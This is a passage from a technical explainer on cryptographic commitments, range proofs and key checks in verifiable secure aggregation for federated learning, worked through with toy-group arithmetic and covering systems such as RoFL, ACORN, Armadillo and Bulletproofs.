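The result is one group element, 256 bits on Curve25519, however long the vector is. With g₁ = 2, g₂ = 13 and h = 3, the vector (3, 4) with blinding 5 gives 8 × 18 × 13 = 1,872, which is 9 modulo 23. Multiplying two such commitments adds the vectors entry by entry. The elements have to be different, because if g₁ and g₂ were both 2, then (3, 4), (4, 3) and (7, 0) would all have the same commitment.

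The vector form hides for the same reason as before, since h^r alone makes every result equally likely. It is binding if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, because anyone with a machine that opens vector commitments in two ways could use it to find the x in h = g^x. They would make each public element themselves as g^a h^b, with random a and b, and give the machine these elements, which look exactly like honestly chosen ones. Writing everything as powers of g turns the two openings into an equation A + Bx = 0 modulo q, in which A and B are known. This gives x unless B is 0, which has a 1 in q chance because the elements contain no information about the b's.

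RiseFL, the system in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023), gives each entry u_j its own commitment g^(u_j) w_j^r, where the public element w_j differs for each entry but r stays the same. Each client therefore needs to secret-share only one blinding value per vector. If the w_j were all equal, dividing one entry's commitment by another's would cancel the blinding, as with the reused 5 above.

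### Hashes, bare powers and ElGamal

A hash can serve as a commitment too. In an example from *switch commitments*, part of the documentation of the cryptocurrency Grin, Alice picks the number 29 for Bob to guess and publishes a hash of 29 and a random number r. If she left out r, Bob could find her number by hashing every possible number and comparing the results with hers. She has to hash the two numbers side by side, because if she hashed their sum, she could later claim that she had used 30 and r − 1. Hash commitments take little computation and don't rely on discrete logarithms, but the hashes of 3 and 4 can't be combined to check that the numbers add up to 7.

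Without the blinding, the commitment is g^v. Multiplying such commitments still gives a commitment to the sum, but g^v hides v only if v is unpredictable. A Diffie–Hellman public key is a commitment of this kind to a private key, and Feldman's *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* introduced a way to check shares that is usually built from such powers. But an entry of a model update may have only 65,536 possible values, and the server could try them all. RoFL depends on small exponents being easy to find. At the end of a round, its server holds g raised to the sum of the updates, and it can recover the sum because the sum is small, for example 32 bits.

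RoFL uses ElGamal commitments, which add a second element to Pedersen's formula, giving (g^v h^r, g^r). The server uses the extra element to check the clients' keys. In the toy group, 3 with blinding 5 becomes the pair (12, 9). No other blinding gives 9, so the value must be 3, which makes binding perfect. Hiding is no longer perfect, because anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can get the 5 from the 9 and then find the value. Lycklama and colleagues say that hiding rests on the discrete logarithm assumption. Strictly, it needs the stronger assumption that nobody who has seen g, h and g^r can tell h^r from a random element.

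| Commitment | Hides a small value? | Binds? | Adds up? | If discrete logarithms become easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of v and r | As long as the hash holds | As long as the hash holds | No | Nothing changes |
| g^v | No | Perfectly | Yes | Anyone can read even unpredictable values |
| Pedersen, g^v h^r | Perfectly | While discrete logarithms are hard | Yes | Cheaters can change the value |
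| ElGamal, (g^v h^r, g^r) | While its assumption holds | Perfectly | Yes | Anyone can read the value |

No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If it is perfectly hiding, every possible value has an opening that fits, so a committer with unlimited computing power can find an opening to a different value. Pedersen makes the corresponding argument for secret sharing and calls his scheme the dual of Feldman's, because his protects the secret unconditionally but relies on a computational assumption to prevent the dealer from distributing inconsistent shares, while Feldman's does the reverse.

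### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. Client 3 can commit to 9, well above the permitted maximum of 3, and its commitment looks as random as any other. In a group of the size used in practice, it could commit to a number near 2^250. The client needs a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hidden value is small.

A commitment also doesn't show that the client masked the value it committed to. Client 3 can commit to its true input of 3 and still send the false masked value 4, so ACORN needs a separate proof that links the commitment to the masked value. Armadillo similarly uses a commitment to link the key that encrypts a client's vector to the key that the client splits among the decryptors.

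A client may not know the value in its own commitment. Anyone who sees another client's commitment, 12, can multiply it by 2 to get 24, or 1 modulo 23, which commits to a value one higher than the original with the same blinding. They can do this without knowing the original value or the blinding. A client can just as easily copy another client's commitment unchanged. The proofs in these protocols therefore also have to establish that the client knows an opening.

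Pedersen notes that a client can show that two commitments hold the same value by revealing only the difference between their blinding values. If the client commits to 3 with blinding value 5 and again with blinding value 4, the commitments are 12 and 4. Their quotient is 3, which is h^1, so the committed values cancelled and the blinding values differ by 1. Pedersen saw no comparably efficient way to prove that two committed values are different.

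### If discrete logarithms become easy

A large enough quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms with Shor's algorithm, and a mathematical advance might make them easy to compute on ordinary machines. Pedersen commitments would then still hide their contents, but they would no longer be binding, so a client could commit to an honest value and later open the commitment to any other value. Bulletproofs, the proof system that RoFL and ACORN use, would still reveal nothing about a client's secret, but a cheater could prove false statements with it. Anyone who computed the exponent between g and h once could reopen every commitment made with that pair.

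The damage would be limited in time, because a cheater has to break binding while the round is running to corrupt the sum. A breakthrough in ten years cannot alter a model trained today. An attack on hiding can still work years later, because the server may have kept the messages. This is a good reason to prefer perfect hiding to perfect binding in federated learning.

Cryptocurrency ledgers keep commitments permanently, whereas a training round has no such archive to protect. Ruffing and Malavolta (2017) point out in *Switch Commitments* that a new algorithm can protect future transactions but cannot repair those already recorded. A post to a cryptocurrency mailing list, *switch commitments (again)*, describes one remedy. The user makes an ordinary Pedersen commitment, but computes its blinding value partly from a hash of an ElGamal commitment to the same amount. If the discrete logarithm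 assumption ever looks unsafe, users reveal the ElGamal commitment and everyone checks it against the old Pedersen one. From then on, only the ElGamal commitment is accepted, because it is perfectly binding.

However, perfectly hiding commitments would not protect the clients' privacy by themselves, because the pairwise masks come from Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which also relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. If the server could compute them and had stored the public keys, it could recover the private keys, and from them the pairwise seeds. It could also decrypt the shares of the self seeds that passed through it, and then unmask every client's vector. Replacing the key agreement would fix this for future rounds, and Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standard replacement, ML-KEM, already works in most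 browsers and web servers.

This replacement would not be enough for RoFL and RiseFL. Both publish g^r next to the commitments, so an attacker could compute r and read the update even if the masks were sound. A protocol keeps the benefit of perfect hiding only if nothing else it publishes determines the blinding values.

### The announcements of December 2026

The assumption came under suspicion in the first week of December 2026. On 2 December three US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and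 have always been there. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

The statement names no algorithm and the companies are withholding their methods, so the public does not know whether the weaknesses are related to discrete logarithms. Outsiders have tried to guess from the technical advice that the National Security Agency issued on 2 December. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda takes the advice's list of algorithms to replace as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the Curve25519 family, are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst is less sure, because the agency already required larger curves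 before it issued this advice. If Valsorda is right, the binding of the commitments in RoFL's and ACORN's prototypes is in doubt now, even without a quantum computer. A larger curve might help, but that depends on the attack, which outsiders have not seen.

### Commitments from lattices

The main alternative comes from lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, in which short vectors are hard to find. A typical lattice commitment has two parts:

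C₁ = A r and C₂ = B r + v (mod q).

A and B are public tables of random numbers, v is the vector to commit to, and r is a list of small random numbers that blinds it. To open the same commitment to a different v, a cheater needs another small list r′ with A r′ = A r. The difference between the two lists is a short, non-zero list that A turns into zeros, and finding one is the hard lattice problem. School algebra would find one quickly if the lists didn't have to be small, so whoever checks an opening must also check that r is small. Hiding rests on a second assumption, that A r and B r together look random. The tables must be generated as carefully as h, because someone who makes A can choose it so that they already know a short, non-zero list that it turns into zeros.

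These commitments can be added only a limited number of times, because each addition also adds the blinding lists. The summed list for a thousand clients can have entries a thousand times as large as one client's, and the designer has to allow for that growth. The second part of the commitment also grows with the length of the vector. Other lattice commitments compress a long vector, but they bind only small entries. This suits model updates better than client keys, whose entries can be any number up to the modulus.

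Lycklama and colleagues tried a lattice encoding in place of ElGamal, for vectors of 8,192 entries with a proof that each entry fits in 8 bits. With Bulletproofs, the client needed 5.5 seconds for the ElGamal version and 16,896 seconds, or almost five hours, for the lattice version. With another proof system, Groth16, the lattice version was faster, at 208 seconds against 610 for ElGamal, although they write that ElGamal did better with every proof system they used. ElGamal with Bulletproofs was still the fastest combination, so most of the lattice version's extra time seems to come from proving statements about lattices with tools made for elliptic curves. A quantum computer that could solve discrete logarithms would also break those tools, so neither lattice version as a whole would have been safe from one.

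Bell and colleagues offer a version of ACORN with the same mixture. It masks with lattices but commits and proves on Curve25519 like the ordinary version, so a quantum computer would break its checks even if its masks held.

In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimates that using it against even the smallest NIST parameters would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is infeasible. The algorithm matters because it shows that security grows more slowly than expected as the structured components get larger, and the group expects the attack to improve. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other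 results strengthen the case for using them. ACORN's masks use structured lattices, with components of 2,048 or more where the standards use 256 to 1,024, while Armadillo's encryption uses a plain random table, which is unstructured.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A client could publish both a Pedersen commitment and a lattice commitment to the same vector and prove its claims about both. A cheating client would then have to break both commitments to change the vector. This would not improve privacy, because an attacker who could read either commitment would learn the vector. The client would also have to produce the slow lattice proofs in addition to the fast Pedersen ones.

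## How does the server check keys and masked vectors against commitments?

The simplest check uses the fact that multiplying commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their inputs. The server multiplies all the clients' commitments and compares the product with a commitment to the sum it has announced. Suppose three clients commit to the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with blinding values 4, 5 and 6 in the toy group, where g = 2 and h = 3. Their commitments are 1, 6 and 13, and the product is 78, which is 9 modulo 23. The blinding values add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11. A commitment to the true sum of 6 with blinding value 4 is 18 × 12 = 216, which is also 9 modulo 23, so the check passes. If client 3 subtracts its false mask of 2 and the server gets 9 as the sum, the commitment to that sum is 6 × 12 = 72, which is 3 modulo 23, and the check fails.

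*PRoVeFL* (2026) uses the simplest form of this test, without blinding. Each number x comes with g^x, so if the server announces a as the sum of x and y, anyone can check it by comparing g^a with g^x × g^y. This checks the server's arithmetic, but g^x doesn't hide an x that someone can guess. *No Vandalism* (2024) uses Pedersen commitments instead. Each client splits every entry and its blinding value into shares for the other clients, who add up the shares they hold. The server uses these sums to rebuild the totals of the entries and of the blinding values, then checks that they match the commitments. It also sends the commitments to the clients so that they can repeat the check.

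The test passes if client 3 commits to 6 and contributes 6, so it is useful only with a limit on inputs. The server must also learn the total of the blinding values without learning any client's own. RiseFL, the system in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, has the clients secret-share their blinding values so that the server can rebuild only the total. The server then doesn't need masked vectors. For each entry, it multiplies the commitments and divides out the blinding, which leaves g raised to the sum. The sum is small enough for the server to recover it from this result.

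### RoFL: the client key as blinding

RoFL also reads the sum from the commitments, but it uses the client keys as blinding values. For each entry w of its vector, a client sends the ElGamal commitment

(g^w h^r, g^r),

where r is the matching entry of its client key. The first element is a Pedersen commitment to the input, and the second is a commitment to the key. The clients agree on their masks and share their secrets exactly as in the sparse-graph protocol, except that the arithmetic is modulo the order of the group.

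With the inputs and keys of the three-client example, the server receives these values:

| Client | Input | Client key | Input commitment g^w h^r | Key commitment g^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Product | | | 18 | 1 |

At the end of the round, the server rebuilds the total of the client keys from shares. The total is 0 in this example because there are no self masks. The server raises g to this total and gets 1, which matches the product of the key commitments. It then divides 18 by h^0 and finds that 18 is 2^6, so the sum is 6.

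If client 3 uses the false key 1, it sends the pair (1, 2). The key commitments now multiply to 8 instead of 1, so the server abandons the round and tries again with other clients. Even without this check, client 3 could not use the false key in a large group to add a number of its choice to the sum. The wrong key leaves a factor of h^3 in the product. Nobody knows h as a power of g, so the exponent would look random and the server's search for a small one would fail. To shift the sum by a chosen amount, the client has to change w, and a separate proof must show that w is within bounds.

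A client could try to pass the key check by using the false key 1 in its input commitment and the true key 9 in its key commitment. Lycklama and colleagues therefore require a proof that both commitments contain the same r.

The key commitment is safe to publish because r is in the exponent. Lycklama and colleagues describe the commitment as the number 0 masked with the key. Ordinary masking would give 0 + r, which is the key itself, so a client in the original protocol could not safely send an equivalent.

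After computing a round's sum, the server can send out the new model and verify that round's proofs while the clients train. If a proof fails, the server abandons the new round and returns to the earlier model. However, it must finish checking the previous round's proofs before it unmasks the new round's sum. Otherwise, a malicious client could replace the model with one designed to make the other clients' updates reveal their training data, and the server would unmask the sum of those updates before noticing.

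### ACORN-detect: one commitment for the input, one for the key

RoFL needs a pair of group elements for every entry. In ACORN-detect, each client instead sends an ordinary masked vector and two commitments, one to its whole input vector and one to its whole client key. Bell and colleagues then have to link the masked vector, the input and the key, which RoFL keeps together.

The client proves by itself that its masked vector is the sum of the input and the key it committed to. In the toy group, client 3's commitment to the input 3 with blinding 6 is 13, and its commitment to the key 9 with blinding 3 is 1. Their product, 13, should be a commitment to the masked value 1 (3 + 9 modulo 11) with the combined blinding 9. The client reveals the combined blinding, and the server checks that 2^1 × 3^9 = 2 × 18 = 36, which is 13 modulo 23.

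Real vectors need a more general proof because ACORN packs several entries into each masked number, much as 3 and 4 can be written together as 403. With 500 clients and 16-bit entries, each masked number holds about ten entries. Each masked number must equal one entry of the key plus a packed group of inputs, so a vector of a million entries gives about 100,000 equations.

The client combines these equations into one by multiplying them by 1, ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, for a random number ρ, and adding them up. If some equations are wrong by amounts d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, the total is wrong by d₀ + d₁ρ + d₂ρ² + …, which is a polynomial in ρ. With 100,000 terms, this polynomial is zero for fewer than 100,000 of the more than 2^250 possible values of ρ, so if any equation is wrong, the total is almost certainly wrong too. The client then proves the combined equation with Bulletproofs.

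If the client could choose ρ, it could pick one of the few values that hide its error. The client therefore computes ρ by hashing its commitments and masked vector. Changing any of these gives a new, unpredictable ρ. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, lets the client produce a proof without waiting for the server to send a random number.

### The cheating example

The remaining condition is that the committed keys add up to the key total that the server rebuilt. In a simplified version of this check, the clients commit to their keys with the blinding values 1, 2 and 3 and reveal only the total, 6. For the honest keys 1, 1 and 9, the commitments are

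- client 1: 2^1 × 3^1 = 6
- client 2: 2^1 × 3^2 = 18
- client 3: 2^9 × 3^3 = 24, or 1 modulo 23.

The key commitments multiply to 108, which is 16 modulo 23. The server rebuilt a key total of 0, and a commitment to 0 with blinding 6 is 3^6, which is also 16 modulo 23.

Client 3 now tries to send the masked value 4 instead of 1, which would raise the sum from 6 to 9. If it commits to the key it really used, 1, its key commitment is 2 × 4 = 8. The product is 6 × 18 × 8 = 864, or 13 modulo 23 instead of 16, so the server's check fails. If client 3 commits to the true key 9 to pass the key check, the input in its other commitment must be 4 − 9 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, which the limit of 3 rules out.

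| Committed input | Committed key | Masked value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 | Every check passes |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | The masked value isn't the sum of input and key |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | The key commitments multiply to 13 instead of 16 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | The input exceeds the limit of 3 |

The key check also catches false shares. Suppose client 3 masks its input correctly but sends out shares of a false secret, and the server therefore rebuilds a key total of 3. The commitments still multiply to 16, but a commitment to 3 with blinding 6 is 8 × 16 = 128, which reduces to 13, so the check fails.

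### Why the clients don't reveal their blinding

A client can't send the server its own blinding value. If client 3 reveals that its blinding value is 3, the server can divide the client's commitment, 1, by 3^3 = 4 to get 6, which is 2^9. This reveals that the key is 9 and the input is 1 − 9, or 3 modulo 11. The clients could aggregate their blinding values securely, as in RiseFL, but ACORN-detect avoids this with a joint proof.

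The server first multiplies all the key commitments and divides by g raised to the key total it rebuilt. Writing k_i for client i's key, r_i for its blinding and k for the rebuilt total, the result is

D = g^(Σk_i − k) × h^(Σr_i).

For vectors, g stands for a list of elements, one per entry. If the keys add up correctly, the power of g cancels and D is a power of h whose exponent is the sum of the clients' blinding values. Otherwise, nobody can find an exponent that gives D as a power of h alone without also finding a discrete logarithm between the public elements. So the clients only need to show that they jointly know such an exponent.

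Schnorr's proof lets a single prover show that they know an r with D = h^r without revealing r. The prover picks a one-time mask m and sends M = h^m. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, the prover answers t = cr + m, and the verifier checks that h^t = D^c × M. The mask m hides r in the answer. Anyone who could answer two different challenges c and c′ for the same M, with answers t and t′, could compute r as (t − t′)/(c − c′), so someone who doesn't know r can answer at most one challenge for each M.

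The answer t is linear in r and m, so if several people each hold part of r, they can answer the same challenge separately and the verifier can add up their answers.

### The six steps of the key check

Bell and colleagues would normally use the Fiat–Shamir transform here as well, but the joint challenge would have to depend on every client's messages, and sending everyone those messages would take too much bandwidth. Instead, the server chooses the challenge and commits to it in advance.

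1. Client i picks a secret number α_i and sends h_i = h^(α_i).
2. The server picks a random challenge c, the same for everyone, and sends client i the commitment h^c × h_i^(β_i), with a fresh random β_i.
3. Client i picks a one-time mask m_i and sends M_i = h^(m_i).
4. The server opens its commitment by sending c and β_i.
5. Client i checks the opening and stops if it doesn't match. Otherwise it sends its answer, t_i = c r_i + m_i, along with α_i.
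6. The server checks that h_i = h^(α_i). It then adds the answers to get t, computes D and accepts if h^t = D^c × M_1 × M_2 × … × M_n.

The final equation holds for honest clients because

h^t = h^(c Σr_i + Σm_i) = (h^(Σr_i))^c × h^(Σm_i),

and D is h^(Σr_i) when the keys add up to k. If the keys are off by δ, the right side of the server's equation has an extra factor of g^(cδ). To make up for it in the answers, the clients would have to write this factor as a power of h.

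In the toy group, suppose the challenge is 5 and the clients pick the one-time masks 2, 7 and 4.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding r_i | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| One-time mask m_i | 2 | 7 | 4 | |
| M_i = 3^(m_i) | 9 | 2 | 12 | Product 9 |
| Answer t_i = 5r_i + m_i (mod 11) | 7 | 6 | 8 | Sum 10 |

Modulo 23, the left side of the final equation is 3^10 = 8. With honest keys, D is 16 and the right side is 16^5 × 9 = 6 × 9 = 54 = 8, so the check passes. With client 3's false key, D is 13 and the right side is 13^5 × 9 = 4 × 9 = 36 = 13, so the check fails.

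The server's commitment hides the challenge until every M_i has arrived. If client 3 knew in step 3 that the challenge would be 5, it could divide the extra factor out of its own message by sending M_3 = 18 instead of 12. The product of the M_i would then be 2, the right side would be 4 × 2 = 8, and the false key would pass the check.

The commitment also stops the server from choosing its challenge after seeing the M_i, which the privacy argument needs to rule out. The purpose of α_i is less obvious. To prove that a client who passes really knows r_i, one imagines running the client twice from step 3 with two different challenges, but the server has already committed to one. Whoever knows α_i can open that commitment to a different challenge. For example, if α_3 = 4 and β_3 = 2, client 3 receives 3^5 × 12^2 = 9. This can also be opened as the challenge 1 with β_3 = 3, since 3 × 12^3 is 9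 as well. A real server can't exploit this because it learns α_3 only after it has opened its commitment. (Bell and colleagues write g instead of h as the base of c in step 2. With h as the base, knowing α_i is enough to reopen the commitment.)

The six steps fit into messages that the clients and server exchange anyway. Clients send the h_i with their public keys and the M_i with their masked vectors. The server opens its challenge when it sends the clients the list of who has dropped out, and the clients answer the challenge when they confirm the list.

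### What the answers reveal

As published, the key check gives the server more than the total. The server can use client i's M_i and t_i to compute h^(t_i) / M_i, which equals h^(c r_i), and then derive h^(r_i). Dividing the client's key commitment by h^(r_i) removes the blinding and leaves g^(k_i). For client 3 this is 6, or 2^9.

In a large group the server can't recover the key from this value, but it can test guesses about the input, because each guess implies a particular key. Guessing every entry of a model update correctly is normally infeasible, but the attack is a real danger when the input has few possible values. If each device adds 1 to one of a million categories, the server needs at most a million guesses to find a device's category. Bell and colleagues' argument that the exchange is zero-knowledge assumes that h^(r_i) is already known, so it doesn't exclude this attack. The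 clients could prevent the attack by adding masks that cancel in the total to their answers, as they do with their vectors.

### Errors that cancel

The key check doesn't prove that any individual key is correct. If clients 2 and 3 both use the mask 2 instead of 5, client 2's key becomes −4 + 2, or 9 modulo 11, and client 3's becomes 1. With the same blinding as before, their key commitments are both 8. The product is 6 × 8 × 8 = 384, which is 16 modulo 23, so the check passes.

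Two clients whose errors cancel do no harm, because their false masks also cancel in the sum. They have in effect agreed on a different mask, which they could have done openly. Once the server has established that every masked vector is the sum of a permitted input and a committed key, the only offset left in the result is Σk_i − k, and the check tests whether this offset is zero.

Errors that cancel out can be harmful when the server doesn't use the sum of all the committed values. Ma and colleagues give an example from Armadillo, where each client commits separately to each key share it sends to a decryptor. A malicious client could change the shares for decryptors that check their commitments, and cancel those changes in the commitment for a decryptor that never checks because it is corrupt or offline. The product of the commitments would stay the same, but the server would rebuild the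 wrong key from the shares it receives.

Armadillo prevents this by raising each commitment to its own random power before multiplying. Suppose a client should commit to the shares 3 and 4 but commits to 5 and 2, which also add up to 7. With the powers 1 and 2, the correct pair gives 1·3 + 2·4 = 11 and the false one 1·5 + 2·2 = 9, so the errors no longer cancel. The powers come from a hash of the commitments, so the client can't choose its errors to suit them. ACORN's proof for the masked vector likewise uses powers of ρ to keep an error in one entry from making up for an error in another.

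### Why the server cannot tell who cheated

In the toy group, the server can tell that the keys are off by 3 when the key commitments multiply to 13 instead of 16. But the product would be the same whether client 1 or client 2 had used the key 4 instead of 1. The server can't identify the client from the individual commitments, because a Pedersen commitment fits every possible key.

A client with a correct key can also make the check fail by sending a random number as its answer in step 5. The server can't test one client's answer alone because it has no independent value for that client's h^(r_i). The failure might also come from someone who submitted a false share, which made the server rebuild the wrong key total.

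The server can identify which client sent each proof about its own input and masked vector, but ACORN-detect still abandons the round if any of these proofs fails. If the key total is wrong, the server needs further exchanges with the clients to find the source, which ACORN-robust adds.

### When an honest client drops out

ACORN-detect as published can also fail when nobody cheats. Ma and colleagues noticed that a phone may send its masked vector and then lose its connection before it answers the challenge. By then the server has counted the phone among the survivors, so its vector is in the sum and its key commitment is in the product, but its answer is missing.

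In the example, suppose client 3 drops out after sending its masked value, its commitments and M_3. The server receives only the answers 7 and 6, which add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11. The left side of the final equation is then 3^2 = 9, while the right side is still 8, so the server abandons the round even though all three clients were honest.

The server can't solve this by leaving client 3 out at the last moment. It would need shares of client 3's private key to remove the leftover masks, but the other clients won't send those shares for a client the server has already listed as a survivor.

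This is a serious fault in a protocol for phones. If each of 500 clients had a 1 percent chance of dropping out between the two messages, fewer than 1 round in 100 would succeed.

Ma and colleagues fix this by moving steps 4 and 5 of the key check into a separate exchange, after the masked vectors arrive but before the server decides which clients have survived. Only clients that have sent both a masked vector and an answer count as survivors. If client 3 disappears at the same point as before, the server treats it as an ordinary dropout and removes its leftover masks. The remaining keys, 1 and 1, add up to the rebuilt total of 2, and D is 6 × 18 / 2^2 = 4. The right side of the final equation is 4^5 × 9 × 2 = 12 × 18 = 216, which reduces to 9 and matches the two answers.

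The repair adds one round of communication, for a total of seven by Ma and colleagues' count. RoFL doesn't need the extra round because clients send their key commitments in the same message as their inputs, so the server can compare the commitments with the rebuilt total without another response from the clients.

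## How does a client prove that a hidden vector is within bounds?

Client 3 can pass the checks on keys and masked vectors with an input of 6 if it also commits to 6. To prevent this, the server needs proof that the committed number lies between 0 and 3, which the client must be able to provide without opening the commitment.

### Convincing the server without telling it more

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover whose statement is false has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

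The verifier learns nothing in the sense that it could have written the whole exchange itself. A record of Schnorr's proof consists of M, the challenge c and an answer t for which h^t = D^c × M. Someone who doesn't know the r in D = h^r can fake a record by choosing c and t first and then computing M. For D = 13 in the toy group, they could choose c = 5 and t = 8 and compute M = 3^8 / 13^5 = 6/4, which is 13 modulo 23. Faked records look exactly like real ones, so a real one can't contain any information about r. Faking doesn't work in a live exchange, because the prover has to send M before seeing the challenge.

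### One equation for a million entries

A range proof for a model update needs at least one equation per entry. The client combines these equations into one using powers of a random number ρ, as it does with the equations for its masked vector. This check works because a nonzero polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, which is the single-variable case of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. With a million equations, the chance that the combined equation holds despite an error is below 2^−230.

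Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the client computes the challenge ρ with a hash, so a cheater can make many attempts before sending a proof. It can change a commitment slightly and hash again until it gets a challenge that lets a false proof pass. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, it would soon succeed, but with a chance of 2^−128, even 2^60 attempts would almost certainly fail.

The hash must also cover everything the client could otherwise adjust afterwards, which is easy to get wrong. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) describes the proof system that RoFL, ACORN and Armadillo use. Bünz and colleagues later corrected a mistake in its section on Fiat–Shamir that the security firm Trail of Bits had reported. In Armadillo, the hash also includes the client's identity and the round's public parameters, so that nobody can copy another client's proof or reuse an old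 one.

### Halving the vectors

Bulletproofs builds on a short proof about an inner product, the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries. For example, the inner product of (3, 4) and (2, 5) is 3×2 + 4×5 = 26, or 4 modulo 11. Suppose a client has committed to both vectors and wants to prove that their inner product is 4 modulo 11. Sending the vectors would take too much bandwidth, so the client and the server fold them in half instead.

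Write x_L and x_R for the left and right halves of x, and ⟨x, y⟩ for the inner product. The client commits to the cross products ⟨x_R, y_L⟩ and ⟨x_L, y_R⟩. The server replies with a random challenge c, and the client computes two vectors of half the length:

x′ = x_L + c x_R and y′ = y_L + c⁻¹ y_R.

Multiplying out gives

⟨x′, y′⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩ + c ⟨x_R, y_L⟩ + c⁻¹ ⟨x_L, y_R⟩.

In the example, the cross products are 4×2 = 8 and 3×5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. If the challenge is 5, its inverse is 9, because 5×9 = 45, which is 1 modulo 11. The first vector shrinks to 3 + 5×4 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11, and the second to 2 + 9×5 = 47, which is 3. Their product is 3. The formula gives 4 + 5×8 + 9×4 = 80, which is also 3 modulo 11.

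A client that falsely claimed an inner product of 5 would have to choose cross products that offset the error before it knew c. Multiplying the formula by c gives a quadratic equation, so the false claim would pass for at most two of the more than 2^250 possible challenges in a real group.

The server holds only commitments to the vectors. It folds the public elements that belong to the entries in a matching way. In each step, the client sends two group elements that contain the cross products and the corrections to the commitment. A vector with 2^20 entries shrinks to one number in 20 steps. Bell and colleagues use a variant whose proof has 2 log₂ n + 4 group elements for vectors of length n, so doubling the length adds two elements. For a million entries, the proof has 44 elements, or about 1.4 kilobytes.

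The proof's size grows logarithmically with the vector's length, but the computing time grows in proportion to the length because the prover and verifier must both process every entry. Stanford University's *Bulletproofs* page notes that verification also takes longer than with SNARKs, another family of short proofs. However, Bulletproofs don't need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them.

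Halving alone is not zero-knowledge, because in the last step the client reveals two numbers computed from all the entries, and the server could use them to test a guess about the whole vector. Ma and colleagues mask the secret vectors to prevent this. The client commits to two random vectors, waits for another challenge χ, and then runs the halving on its secret vectors plus χ times the random ones. The masked vectors are uniformly random, so the final two numbers reveal nothing about the secret ones.

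### Entries that are 0 or 1

When devices vote for categories, each entry should be 0 or 1. These are the only numbers for which x(x − 1) = 0. In ACORN, the client commits to each entry x together with a second number y and proves that y = x − 1 and xy = 0. For a random ρ, both conditions fit into one product:

(x − ρ)(y + ρ) = ρ − ρ².

An honest client satisfies this equation with x = 1 and y = 0, or with x = 0 and y = −1. If it commits to x = 2 and y = 1, the left side is 2 + ρ − ρ², which exceeds the required ρ − ρ² by 2. If it commits to x = 2 and y = 0 instead, the left side is 2ρ − ρ², which is too large by ρ. The client multiplies the product for each entry by a different power of another random number and adds the results, which leaves one inner product to prove.

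To show that it voted for exactly k categories, the client also proves that its entries add up to k. Bell and colleagues merge this equation into the others, so it adds practically no overhead. The sum proof would be useless without the first proof, because a client could add 5 votes to one category and subtract 4 from another, and its entries would still add up to 1, like an honest vote.

### Entries up to a limit

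The entries of a model update can take more than two values. A client can prove that a number fits in 16 bits by committing to its binary digits, then showing that each is 0 or 1 and that they add up to the number when weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on. In the version by Bünz and colleagues, such a proof contains only 17 group elements and numbers in total. But the client has to process 16 digits per entry, or 16 million for an update with a million entries.

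ACORN replaces the digits with squares. A whole number x lies between 0 and t − 1 exactly when x(t − 1 − x) is not negative, since otherwise one factor is negative and the other positive. A sum of squares can't be negative, so writing an expression as a sum of squares proves that it isn't. ACORN uses the expression 4x(t − 1 − x) + 1. With t = 16, the permitted entries run from 0 to 15:

| Entry x | 4x(15 − x) + 1 | As three squares |
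|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1² + 0² + 0² |
| 5 | 201 | 14² + 2² + 1² |
| 7 | 225 | 15² + 0² + 0² |
| 15 | 1 | 1² + 0² + 0² |
| 16 | −63 | None exist |
| 17 | −135 | None exist |

Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 reduces the number of squares needed from four to three. Some numbers, such as 7, are not the sum of three squares and need four (4 + 1 + 1 + 1). Legendre proved that these are the numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, and those numbers multiplied by a power of 4. They all leave a remainder of 0 or 3 when divided by 4. The expression always leaves a remainder of 1, so three squares are enough for every permitted entry.

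If u, v and w are the numbers to square, the client has to prove that

(2x − 15)² + u² + v² + w² = 226.

For x = 5 this is 25 + 196 + 4 + 1. The right side is 1 + (t − 1)² for every entry. The client therefore commits to a vector four times as long as its update, instead of sixteen times for 16-bit entries, and combines the equations into an inner product of this vector with itself. Armadillo allows entries from −B to B and uses 4x² + u² + v² + w² = 4B² + 1.

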